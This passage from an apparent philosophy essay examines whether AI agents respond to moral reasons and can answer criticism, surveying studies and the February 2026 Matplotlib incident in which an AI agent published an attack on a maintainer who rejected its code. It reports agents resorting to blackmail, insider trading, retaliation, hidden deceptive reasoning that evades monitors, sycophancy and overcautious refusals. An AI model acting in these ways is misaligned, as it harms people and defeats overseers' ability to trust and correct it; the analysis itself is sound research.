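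The landlord who says it is wrong to leave a leaking boiler alone, because he knows most people think so, raises the same difficulty. One could wait to see what he says about a case in which public opinion is no guide. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues recommend something similar for language models, using questions the models can't have met before, such as an odd one about artificial insemination and tangled family relationships. They also recommend changing many details of each case, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to one's wife is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

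If a model's answers changed when the morally relevant details of a case changed, and stayed the same when only irrelevant details did, even in cases nobody had written about, it would be hard to say why this was only an imitation of responding to moral reasons. Véliz would still object that nothing mattered to the model, but this objection concerns its lack of feeling, and no pattern of answers could rebut it.

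*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "competence" in an older sense from the cognitive sciences, where competence is an underlying capacity and "performance" is how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A model may fail a test because it can't put its answer in the required format, even though it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. So a single test result, whether a success or a failure, doesn't prove whether a model has the capacity being tested.

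### Picking out what matters

Most experiments on the moral judgement of language models are too easy a test of receptivity. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that had appeared since 2020. Almost all presented the model with a short, tidy case in which the experimenter had already picked out the relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. The same worry arose about the autistic participants who could answer questions about a possibility once someone had raised it. An agent clearing out patient files, for example, has to notice for itself that one of the patients is waiting for an operation.

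Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to test whether language models respond to moral reasons. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which features of a case were morally relevant, how much each mattered and why, what the right verdict was, and what else one would need to know. Members of the public answered the same questions. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs.

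On twelve cases from earlier studies, the judges thought that four of the six models were better than the public at identifying the relevant features. The second experiment used twelve new cases, with less morally loaded language and with the relevant facts buried among irrelevant details. On these, none of the models did better than the public, and three did worse. The estimates imply that a judge would prefer GPT-4o's answer to a member of the public's about 58% of the time on the old cases, and would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 41% of the time on the new ones. But the models were about as good as people at explaining why the features they had identified mattered and at reaching a conclusion.

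These differences are modest, the models are old by now, and the comparison was a little unfair to them, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. The judges also thought professional philosophers' answers to the new cases were no better than the public's. Either moral philosophers are no better than anyone else at noticing what matters, or the judges weren't very good at recognising better answers.

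Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic about newer models. They reanalysed MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good answer should contain. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench*, present it as a way to distinguish coherent moral reasoning from surface-level compliance. Leading models had scored only about 60 to 75% against the philosophers' checklists. Zhu and Lazar point out that a sensible answer to a dilemma needn't mention everything that bears on it, so they asked the models to write checklists too. On 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's checklists captured 89% of what was in the philosophers', GPT-5.4's captured 88%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's captured 83.6%. In another comparison, across eleven models, considerations found only in the models' checklists outnumbered those found only in the philosophers'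 by more than two to one.

This makes it hard to argue that language models don't know what sorts of things matter morally. But much smaller models did almost as well. LLaMA 3.1 8B captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored only 53.5% against Gemini's 71.9%. Checklist scores therefore seem to miss something that separates good answers from poor ones. Listing everything that might matter in a dilemma is easier than telling what matters most, and a long enough list will leave out very little. The dilemmas were also clearly presented as dilemmas, unlike a patient's record in a folder of old files.

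### Changing the wording

Several experiments have tested whether models' moral judgements shift in response to changes that ought not to affect them. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. They also cite Cheung and colleagues (2025), who found that rewording a question could reverse a model's advice, and that models exaggerate some human biases in moral decisions, including omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. The wording effect is stronger evidence against models responding to moral reasons, because no moral view makes the answer depend on how someone phrases the question. A strong omission bias might just be a strict moral view, since many philosophers think that doing harm really is worse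 than allowing it.

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (September 2026), Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans tested what models do as well as what they say. They put nine models in charge of three simulated jobs. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions require a manager's approval. In another, a customer of a financial service asks what the company does with his data, but the agent has instructions to send him a link to the privacy policy rather than answer. In the third, the agent may recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost.

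Each agent had to decide whether to take a particular action, and a reasonable person could have defended either choice. The researchers wrote every scenario in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness. The leak, for example, ranged from a contained one to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. They ran each combination 100 times.

The agents mostly responded to the stakes in an orderly way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it cost next to nothing and in 2% when it would have taken half the customer's monthly pension. The agent's choices swung back and forth noticeably as the stakes rose in only five of the 27 pairings of a model with a scenario. But with the elderly customer, GPT-5.4 recommended the upgrade less and less often as the price went up, then more often again at the highest price, rather like the concertgoer who can see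 that $5 million is too much for a ticket but can't see that $6 million is.

The wording had a much more worrying effect. In one scenario, at one level of seriousness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action almost every time under one wording and almost never under another, a difference of 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, rewording a scenario changed how often the model took the action by more than 50 points in at least one case.

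Libert and colleagues combined four things into a score for each scenario: whether an agent's choices were steady across wordings, whether they followed the stakes in an orderly way, whether they were predictable from one run to the next, and whether the agent chose correctly in versions with only one defensible choice. A perfect score is 1. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Chemical leak | Customer's data | Upgrade | Largest difference from rewording |
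|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 points |

An agent's success in one job did not predict its success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, handled the leak almost perfectly but the customer's data very poorly. Libert and colleagues conclude that these agents don't follow any coherent policy, and that it may make little sense to speak of aligning them with human values.

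That conclusion goes further than the question of receptivity requires. An agent that switches between two defensible choices hasn't ignored a sufficient reason. A nurse torn between two reasonable treatments might let the tone of a colleague's note decide it, and nobody would say that she couldn't recognise reasons. If the tone decided it nearly every time, only her way of settling ties would be odd.

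The versions with only one defensible choice are therefore better evidence. In these, for example, the manager might approve the intervention, or nothing urgent might be happening at the site. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored so highly that they must have handled the leak almost perfectly in these versions. GPT-5.4 made the right choice every time with the customer's data, although its choices in the ambiguous versions of that scenario were erratic. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, so consistently favoured answering the customer directly in the ambiguous versions that it sometimes still did so after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said he would rather read the policy online. It made the right choice in about seven in ten of these runs.

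So some agents do recognise a decisive reason when someone states it plainly, at least in some jobs. Libert and colleagues admit that three scripted scenarios are a small sample, and they leave open why wording affects what the agents do. The agents may have a stable policy that the wording partly hides, just as a tired person may misread a form and act against her own views. Or they may have no stable policy, and the wording helps to determine what they do. The results fit both explanations, but the second would be bad news for anyone who hopes that the models are more than facsimiles.

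### Weighing excuses

To take part in holding people responsible, an agent must also recognise which facts make someone less to blame. Yu, Kong and colleagues tested 32 models on this in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (October 2026). In one of their stories, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose which. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them, but the platoon leader does and chooses that building anyway. The soldier who carries out the strike also knows. The models had to rate each man's responsibility and blame as "no", "low", "medium" or "high".

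The best model, Grok-4.3, gave exactly the same answer as the human judges 58% of the time. Its rankings of the people within a story had an average correlation of 0.63 with the judges' rankings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The judges were two psychologists, who agreed with each other on 86.8% of the questions. The researchers discarded the rest, so the models were tested only on questions the two agreed on, which makes 58% look worse. But two psychologists are a narrow sample of human opinion, and a reasonable person could call the soldier's blame "low" when they called it "medium".

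Yu and colleagues also studied the internal activity of five small models, with at most about eight billion weights. They first tested whether they could use this activity to tell if someone in the story had acted intentionally, had a duty to prevent the harm, acted freely, foresaw the harm or could have prevented it. In three of the five models, they could do this for intention and duty with nearly 90% accuracy. They then altered the activity to strengthen or weaken the signal for one of these factors. Strengthening the signal for intention or duty tended to increase the blame a model assigned, and weakening it tended to reduce the blame. This happened in all five models when the researchers intervened partway through the processing, and random alterations of the same size didn't explain it.

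Of the findings in these experiments, this one comes closest to answering the facsimile problem directly. The model's verdict depended on something inside it that corresponded to a morally relevant fact, which a plausible explanation printed beside the verdict could not establish. However, the effects were less consistent for coercion, ignorance and inability to prevent the harm, which are the facts behind Strawson's ordinary excuses. A model hundreds of times larger also may not work in the same way, and what affects a model's verdict on a general in a story may not affect the model's own conduct.

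### Judging and doing

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. These correspond to receptivity and reactivity. He thinks the best models probably reason about moral problems better than the average person. But he says his group has mostly studied analytical competence, and he admits it may not be the best route to practical competence, just as people who want to behave better don't usually start by studying moral philosophy.

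Snoswell and colleagues go further and say that the moral understanding of language models far exceeds their moral behaviour. They cite, among other studies, Kumar and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained to refuse harmful requests could easily be made to carry them out when operating a web browser. Such a model can state which requests it should refuse and still carry them out. But there is far more evidence about what models say than about what they do. Only two of the 69 papers in the survey put models in an interactive setting where earlier choices affected later ones.

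A gap between what an agent judges to be right and what it does wouldn't by itself show that the agent can't be responsible. The moderately responsive clerk has the same gap and can still be responsible, and the gap is a large part of why the patient is angry with him.

But the clerk recognises the reason while he is at the shredder. A model might condemn deleting a patient's record in one conversation, then delete one the next day in the middle of a long task, without the patient's interests influencing what it did. That would look less like weakness of will than a failure to notice the reason. If it happened regularly, the model would be receptive to moral reasons in conversation but not while working. To distinguish weakness of will from a failure to notice, a researcher would have to ask the model for its verdict just before it acted, or change the considerations in its written reasoning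 and see whether its conduct changed too. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper that tested whether a model's justification actually led to its verdict, let alone to its behaviour.

Trivial features of a situation can also influence how models behave. Libert and colleagues found that rewording another scenario changed an agent's rate of illegal insider trading by up to 88.7 percentage points. They also report that Sehwag and colleagues (2025) made models more likely to take dangerous actions by giving the models' tools more innocent names. In a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, an agent could resort to blackmail. Calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name affected how often it did so more than removing the goal conflict meant to tempt it. Like the shoplifter with the sulky teenager, these agents hold back because of something that is not a reason to hold back.

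Models can also be too obedient. Lazar says that training them to follow rules has made them insist that users follow rules too, even absurd or unjust ones. One would expect this of an agent that had learned what people forbid but not why. He also says that OpenAI's Codex refused to help him find people on internet forums who had asked how to get around such rules. Anthropic's Claude was reluctant but explained why, and became less reluctant when he addressed its concerns. This anecdote, from soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, describes an agent whose conduct changed when someone gave it a reason, but it doesn't show whether a bad reason would have worked just as well.

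### Which standard do they meet?

No current system is strongly reasons-responsive, which would require it to act on sufficient reasons every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes kept answering the customer when it had sufficient reason to send him the link. No human meets this standard either, so failing it doesn't count against the models.

The weak standard is fairly easy to assess because a single suitable response meets it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped recommending an upgrade when the price reached half of a customer's pension, and the price seems to be the best explanation for the change. But agents with bizarre patterns of response also meet this standard.

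It is hardest to tell whether language models meet the moderate standard. It requires no more reactivity than the weak standard, so the upgrade case may be enough for that part. But it also requires the agent to recognise sufficient reasons in an understandable pattern that includes some moral ones. The orderly response to rising stakes and the checklists are both evidence that models do this. The effects of wording are evidence against it, because it is difficult to understand an agent that treats something as a reason in one paragraph and ignores it in a paraphrase. Even Tony, who couldn't see why your pain mattered, would presumably have failed to see it however you described the pain.

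People are sensitive to wording too, and *Agentic Large Language Models* warns against holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet. Libert and colleagues didn't give their scenarios to people, so we don't know how much human operators' decisions would vary across five different memos about a chemical leak. But it is hard to believe that nearly all of them would intervene after one memo and nearly all would hold back after another.

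The result also depends on what is being tested. Libert and colleagues report that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, could change an agent's rate of rule-breaking by up to 48 percentage points. The same weights can therefore produce agents that behave quite differently. Fischer and Ravizza would hold fixed the mechanism that led to an act, which for a language model agent presumably includes its settings and tools as well as its weights. The mechanism shouldn't include the exact wording of the task, because if every wording created a new mechanism, no agent could ever respond inconsistently to two descriptions of the same thing.

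The most plausible view is that some current agents meet the moderate standard in some kinds of situation, mainly familiar ones in which someone has set out the relevant facts and one choice is clearly better. There is no good evidence that any of them meets it across the range of work that companies now give them. Fischer and Ravizza can accept this piecemeal verdict because they assess the mechanism behind a particular act. Vargas can too, because he thinks that someone can be a responsible agent in one setting and not in another. The verdict fits less well with Wallace, who treats the ability to grasp moral reasons as a general competence. An agent that could grasp them only when they were presented in certain ways wouldn't really have that competence.

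Several results would support a more favorable conclusion about whether language models respond to moral reasons. An agent might keep choosing the clearly better option in hundreds of unfamiliar cases, however the researchers worded them. It might stop partway through clearing out files because it noticed, unprompted, that a patient was still waiting for an operation. Experiments like those of Yu and colleagues, repeated on a much larger model, might show that the same internal signal affects both its verdicts and its actions.

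Other results would support a harsher conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have stopped recommending the upgrade only because the text mentioned an elderly customer and a pension. A researcher could test this by making the customer a wealthy retired banker who had asked for the upgrade himself and understood what it cost. If the agent still wouldn't recommend it, its apparent concern for the first customer would look much more like a reaction to certain words, and the agent might meet only the weak standard.

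## Can language models answer criticism?

Suppose the hospital's agent deletes the record of the patient who was waiting for an operation. The archivist writes to it, "You deleted her file without checking whether anyone still needed it." To answer the archivist well, the agent needs the five abilities that Hugh needed in his quarrel with Carla. It has to understand the charge, take it as a charge against itself, give its reasons for acting, judge whether the charge is justified, and either put things right or defend itself.

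Any current language model can reply fluently to a message like hers, but it is much harder to establish whether the reply has anything to do with why the agent deleted the file.

### Cross-examining nine models

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, questioned nine models about 200 moral dilemmas. Because the dilemmas had no clearly right answer, the researchers graded how well each model defended its verdict rather than the verdict itself.

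They relied on a catalogue of common forms of argument by Douglas Walton and others. Each form comes with critical questions about the points where such an argument is most likely to fail. If someone argues that a nurse should break a promise because keeping it would harm a patient, for example, one can ask how likely the harm is and whether breaking the promise might do harm too. The test had four steps:

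1. The model read a dilemma and gave a verdict in its own words. The researchers collected the reasoning it produced before the verdict and the justification it then gave to the reader.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided which form of argument each text mainly used, and reworded that form's critical questions to fit the people and events in the dilemma.
3. The model answered the questions, once in defence of its reasoning and once in defence of its justification.
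4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each marked the defence. For every answer, they judged whether the claims were reasonable to believe, whether they were relevant and whether they gave enough support. They then marked the defence as a whole, and noted separately whether the model had kept to a steady position.

This produced 6,778 scored defences, counting each defence once for each judge. The judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed on at least one point, and human reviewers settled the disagreements.

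| Model | Average quality (0 to 1) | Scored defences with a failure | Steadiness of position (0 to 1) | Same form of argument in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | 0.90 | Reasoning hidden |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 0.81 | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 0.86 | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 0.91 | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 0.53 | 62.5% |
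| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 0.91 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 0.91 | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 0.72 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 0.62 | 58.0% |

The models' answers were almost always relevant to the questions, so the models could identify which part of their argument was being challenged. Henselmans and colleagues think this counts against the strongest version of the facsimile problem, on which an imitated argument would fail once someone questioned its steps. But models learn from writing that contains objections and replies as well as arguments, so a good imitation might also hold up under standard questions. The questions were also milder than the archivist's complaint, because the model's verdict had not harmed anyone.

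When a defence failed, the model had usually weakened its claim. Low-scoring defences were about as long as high-scoring ones, but they used words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could" about one and a half times as often. For example, a model might say that a surgeon should report a colleague who drinks, then say under questioning that it could depend on how much he drinks. This change may be a sensible correction or a way of avoiding commitment, and the scores don't distinguish the two. Claude Sonnet 4.6's high failure rate may therefore only mean that it qualifies its claims more readily, so it doesn't show that the model is bad at answering criticism.

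The choice of judges is another limitation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the questions, marked the answers and was one of the models under test. GPT-5.4, which had the best results, also marked the answers. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since Claude did about equally badly under both judges, and the two almost never disagreed about GPT-5.4's failures. But they disagreed about 29% of Claude's defences, and two language models may well share a bias towards a certain style of answer. Some of Llama 3.3's poor results came from a formatting problem that led the judges to mark the wrong text.

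### Defending a stranger's diary

Models readily treat criticism as addressed to them, at least in what they write, replying in the first person and defending what "I" said. However, a model usually can't see its earlier private reasoning when someone questions it later. Henselmans and colleagues therefore had to paste that reasoning back into the conversation, and the model had to take their word that it was its own. Fenoglio writes in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) that models have some ability to recognise their own earlier writing, but the results depend on how researchers ask. A model might therefore defend another model's reasoning just as willingly if someone told it the reasoning was its own.

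Whether the archivist can learn the agent's real reasons also depends on whether the agent can see the reasoning that led it to delete the file. If it can't, it has to work out a plausible explanation from what is left in the conversation, and she could do much the same by reading the log.

The comparison between reasoning and justification is more concerning. In each of the eight models whose reasoning the researchers could study, the main form of argument in the reasoning differed from that in the justification on at least 20% of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but about 16% of the justifications. For example, a model might decide that a woman should tell her father the truth because she owes him honesty, but justify this to the user by saying that he would find out anyway.

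This needn't be dishonest. People often have two reasons for a decision and mention the one their listener will accept most easily. Some of the differences may also be labelling errors, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled every text and had to pick a single form for each. For Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers had only the company's summary of the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues (2026), whom Henselmans and colleagues cite, found that such summaries can misrepresent the original reasoning.

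Henselmans and colleagues also found that the models defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications. The difference was at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for any of the qualities they scored. It may be due to the models having both texts to draw on when defending their reasoning, but only the justification when defending their justification.

### Real reasons

Even a full record of a model's reasoning might not reveal why the model acted. Henselmans and colleagues review several experiments on whether stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models pushed towards particular answers could make up a case for them without mentioning the push. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that the reasoning of more capable models tended to be less faithful. In 2025 Chua and colleagues trained reasoning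 models to behave harmfully in a narrow way. The models sometimes planned deception openly, but sometimes gave innocent-sounding explanations that someone monitoring them would not find suspicious.

The effects of wording that Libert and colleagues found suggest a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made opposite decisions under two wordings of the same task. If someone had asked it to defend each decision and it had done so well, both defences would probably have discussed the stakes and the people involved without mentioning the wording, which caused the difference.

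Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, studied how training and instructions change the reasons that models give. They fine-tuned copies of three fairly small models, which means they trained them further on a small, specialised set of examples. One copy of each model was trained on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, drawn from Reddit discussions, and another on reversed, much more self-interested versions of those rules. The models then faced 100 dilemmas. In some, a personal assistant discovered that its user was keeping a secret from his partner, such as an addiction. The assistant had to decide whether to reveal the secret, and had to explain its decision.

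The copies that had learned the reversed rules tended to give self-interested reasons, such as avoiding trouble, where the original models appealed to safety. They also used the language of safety for new purposes, such as justifying silence as "setting boundaries". A system prompt, a set of instructions given before the conversation, could suppress this pattern or bring it out, and could even override the original models' concern for safety.

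This study makes it difficult to judge how well the models behaved, because Nguyen and colleagues describe concealment as the safe choice when they set up the dilemmas but treat it as a symptom of misalignment when they summarise the results. The changes in the models' explanations are easier to interpret. They show that training can alter the reasons a model gives, but not that those reasons are false. Someone brought up by swindlers, for example, may sincerely give selfish reasons for what he does.

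The effect of the system prompt is more troubling for a critic. The archivist may never see the agent's instructions, and a different paragraph in them might have led the same model to give her a different account of itself. Nguyen and colleagues defend using such accounts anyway. They say that holding someone accountable means judging the explanation he offers, and that a model's explanation can help people trace harmful conduct back to the model's training, even if the model made the explanation up afterwards. This is a good reason to keep records of what models say. But if Hugh had made up his explanation, it wouldn't have answered Carla, however much it revealed about him.

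Some evidence suggests that models can report on what is happening inside them. Fenoglio describes an experiment in which Lindsey added the pattern of internal activity for a known concept to a running model, then checked whether this affected what the model said about its own state. Lindsey concluded that current models have a limited kind of introspection, but that it is highly unreliable and depends on the context. In other studies, models that researchers had fine-tuned to behave in a certain way could describe that tendency when asked.

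These results suggest that a model might know its habits better than its reasons for a particular action. It might be able to tell the archivist that it tends to delete files too readily, but not why it deleted this one. People have this problem too. A man who snaps at his wife may blame her tone when he is just hungry. But his wife has known him for years and can often tell when his explanation is wrong, while the archivist has very little to check the agent's explanation against.

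### Giving way to the critic

A critic learns little from an apology if the agent would have apologised whatever the critic said. Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with users to please them. Henselmans and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that models sometimes agreed with a user instead of telling the truth.

Suppose the archivist thinks there is an even chance that the agent was at fault. The agent admits fault in 90 out of every 100 cases in which it was at fault, but also in 80 out of every 100 in which it wasn't. Of those 170 admissions, 90 are correct, so an admission raises the probability that the agent was at fault only from 50% to about 53%. If the agent wrongly admitted fault in 10 out of every 100 cases instead of 80, an admission would raise the probability to 90%.

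A test of whether a model can judge criticism has to include both sound and unsound criticism. Haas and colleagues propose putting pressure on a model in cases where researchers already know the right answer, to see whether it gives way. In some experiments, researchers have models debate each other and assign one of them a wrong answer to defend. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that this debater was prone to concede, which suggests that whether a model gives way depends partly on who is right. But these debates were about matters such as reading comprehension, and conceding to another model is different from agreeing with a user who is upset.

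In the study by Henselmans and colleagues, the models rarely backed down. 96.7% of their defences contained no phrases such as "you're right" or "on reflection", and the models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1%. But the critical questions didn't include any claim that the models were wrong, so a sycophantic model had little to agree with. And because the dilemmas had no right answer, the researchers couldn't tell whether a model that did back down was right to do so.

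Hedging, the models' most common fault, is also a way of failing to answer criticism. A model that replies "That may have been somewhat hasty in certain respects" neither admits nor denies the charge. Henselmans and colleagues cite Walton and Krabbe's point that it is useless to argue with someone who retreats at every difficulty, or with someone who never takes anything back. They recommend experiments in which a model has a real role and the people affected by its decisions take part. Evaluators could then credit the model for concessions it owed those people and penalize it for concessions that merely pleased them.

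### Who would be answering?

Suppose the agent deleted the file on Monday and the archivist complains on Tuesday. She might be criticising the model's weights, Monday's conversation, or the character the developer trained the model to play.

The weights are the same on both days, but her complaint doesn't change them.

If Monday's conversation is still open, she can object there, and the agent could restore the file and check the others before continuing. Within a single conversation, criticism can work much as it does between people. If the conversation has ended, a new one starts without any record of what led to the deletion. The agent may still write that it is sorry it deleted the file, but it would be relying on her account of what happened.

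She addresses the character by name, and a complaint that the agent was careless seems to be about the character. But the character has no record of its own about what happened on Monday, and it acts only when a model is running.

If the software keeps a log, an agent criticised on a later day can look up what it did. A man who learns from a video that he insulted his host while drunk can sincerely apologise for something he doesn't remember, and perhaps the agent can too. It could also save a note to check the waiting list before deleting anything. That might make it more careful next week, but only if the software shows it the note, and other copies of the model would behave as before.

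Retraining can change every copy of a model, but the developer decides which exchanges to use. Owen became more reliable because he came to see what his lateness had done to Ruth. A developer could use thousands of invented examples to train a model to check waiting lists, and never use the archivist's complaint. If her complaint led the developer to do this, she would have taught the developer something, and the next model would behave better as a result.

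The improvement would still have value. People don't think less of a considerate man because his parents taught him to be considerate before he had done anything wrong. But "I'll be more careful next time" would be a strange promise, because the agent could do little to make sure it kept its word.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that a person in Rawls's sense must persist over time. Rawls took people to exercise the two moral powers "over a complete life", and they aren't sure that a momentary person is even possible. They say a model that ran for a few minutes could perhaps be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. They therefore rule out bare models and say an artificial person would need software that gave it memory, stable dispositions and commitments that continued over time. They don't adopt any theory of what makes an agent the same from one day to the next,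 and they treat what happens if an agent splits or merges as a separate puzzle.

An agent can answer criticism even if it exists only briefly. One that existed for a week could do wrong on Monday, be criticized for it on Tuesday and make amends by Friday, provided its commitments lasted that long. An apology requires more persistence than an explanation, because an agent about to disappear could explain what it had done but could hardly commit to behaving better.

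### The agent that apologised

A dispute in February 2026 involved a real apology of this kind. Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a free library that programmers use to draw charts. Willison (2026) recounts that an AI agent going by the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change that might have made the library slightly faster. When Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the proposal, the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 February.

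404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes what the agent wrote about Shambaugh's decision: "Not because it was wrong. Not because it broke anything." The agent accused him of "gatekeeping" and said he had decided that AI agents weren't welcome.

Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, explains that the project required a human to be involved in any new code, to limit the burden on volunteers. He had also set this task aside so that a beginner could learn from it, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to do it himself. An agent that could judge criticism would have had to consider whether these were good reasons, but in its post this agent treated them as a cover for prejudice.

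Shambaugh also replied to the agent directly. He said he would extend it grace and hoped it would do the same for him, as one might say to a touchy colleague. The agent later published an apology, which Longterm Wiki records under the title *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. "Truce" is an odd word because a truce ends a fight between two sides, and Shambaugh had only turned down some code.

Whether the apology was any good depends partly on why the agent wrote the attack. Shambaugh considers two explanations. A human may have told the agent to write the post or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the attack may have resulted from the agent's "soul" file, a document describing its personality. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software whose standard soul file contains instructions to be helpful, to be resourceful and to "have opinions". The file also includes the lines "You're not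 a chatbot. You're becoming someone," and an invitation to rewrite the file as the agent learns who it is. Shambaugh suggests that an agent with such instructions might have treated the rejection as an attack on its identity.

Shambaugh thinks the danger is about the same whichever explanation is right, because either way people can now use agents to harass others on a large scale. But who should apologise depends heavily on the explanation. If someone told the agent to retaliate, an apology that blamed the agent's own temper would be false, and the person who gave the order would owe Shambaugh an explanation.

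In a later post in the series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reported that the operator had come forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source projects on its own. He said he had neither ordered the agent's post about Shambaugh nor read it before it appeared, and he personally apologised to Shambaugh. His account is hard for outsiders to check. 404 Media notes that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, people were behind much of what looked like agent behaviour.

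The Decoder reports that the operator also switched the agent between several AI models. So one model may have written the attack, another the apology, and a third may have dealt with the next maintainer who turned the agent down. The agent's name, its accounts and perhaps its soul file could have stayed the same throughout, so if anything learned a lesson, the best candidate is the character they sustained. A sentence in the file about respecting maintainers could have guided every later model, but the agent or its operator could have deleted it the next day.

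An apology also needs some effort to repair the damage. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its blog. To make amends, the agent would at least have had to correct the post for readers who knew nothing else about Shambaugh.

News coverage of the dispute led to a second wrong that is useful for comparison. The technology site Ars Technica published an article with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, then withdrew it and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them. Shambaugh had asked the publication for a correction and an explanation, and he did not need to ask the tool for either.

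### Questions, discussion and sanctions

In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) calls an agent accountable to a forum, meaning a person or group entitled to judge it, if the forum can ask what the agent did, discuss the answer with it and impose a sanction. His first example is Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that limited the English king's power. Any four members of a council of twenty-five barons could bring a complaint to the king and demand that he put it right, and the council could use force if he didn't.

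Kun thinks that much of today's AI fails the test. Houston's school district, for instance, rated teachers with a secret algorithm and used the ratings to help decide who got a pay rise and who lost their job. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the algorithm reached its results, and the teachers took about a decade to win in court.

A language model agent does better on the first two parts of the test, because anyone who can write to it can ask what it did and argue with its answer. The Houston teachers would have welcomed an algorithm they could question in plain English, but they would also have needed its answers to be true. A persuasive false explanation might have left them worse off than no explanation. Developers sometimes withhold evidence that would help people check an explanation. OpenAI, for example, encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning.

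Sanctions are harder to apply. Kun says that there is no accountability without them, and that they exist mainly to improve future conduct. The matplotlib maintainers could refuse the agent's code, but when one did, the agent responded by attacking that maintainer. The maintainers could have blocked its account, but its operator could have opened another under a new name. They also couldn't easily sanction the operator while he was anonymous.

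In many of Kun's examples, the forum questions the people behind a system, not the system. He cites an audit of the hiring company pymetrics as a success. Outside auditors examined whether the company's algorithm treated groups of applicants fairly, and its staff answered their questions, so the algorithm didn't have to. The company had 30 days to fix any fault before the auditors published their findings. An arrangement like this could protect people from careless agents even if no agent could answer for itself.

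Fenoglio thinks that in exchanges between people and language models, only the people can be accountable, however capable the models become. On his view, to make a commitment is to occupy a position among others who can challenge it, impose sanctions and withdraw their trust. Good replies can't show that a model occupies that position, because the position depends on how others treat the model and what the model stands to lose. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position.

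As a first step, an agent could have a single registered identity, a record of complaints that neither it nor its operator could edit, and permissions it would lose if it broke its commitments. A maintainer on another project could then read the agent's apology to Shambaugh, reject its code and see how it responded.

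## Arguments for and against counting AI systems as responsible

An agent with a registered identity and permissions to lose would be easier to sanction, but that doesn't settle whether it could deserve blame. Some philosophers think that certain AI systems can already deserve blame in a limited sense. Others think that no system built like today's could, whatever institutions people set up around it.

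### A ruthless taxi

Travis drives a taxi and cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. He can't drive round him, turning back would take time, and nobody is watching, so he runs him over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also profit, and it has learned that breaking traffic rules increases profit when nobody is looking. In the same situation, it also runs the man over.

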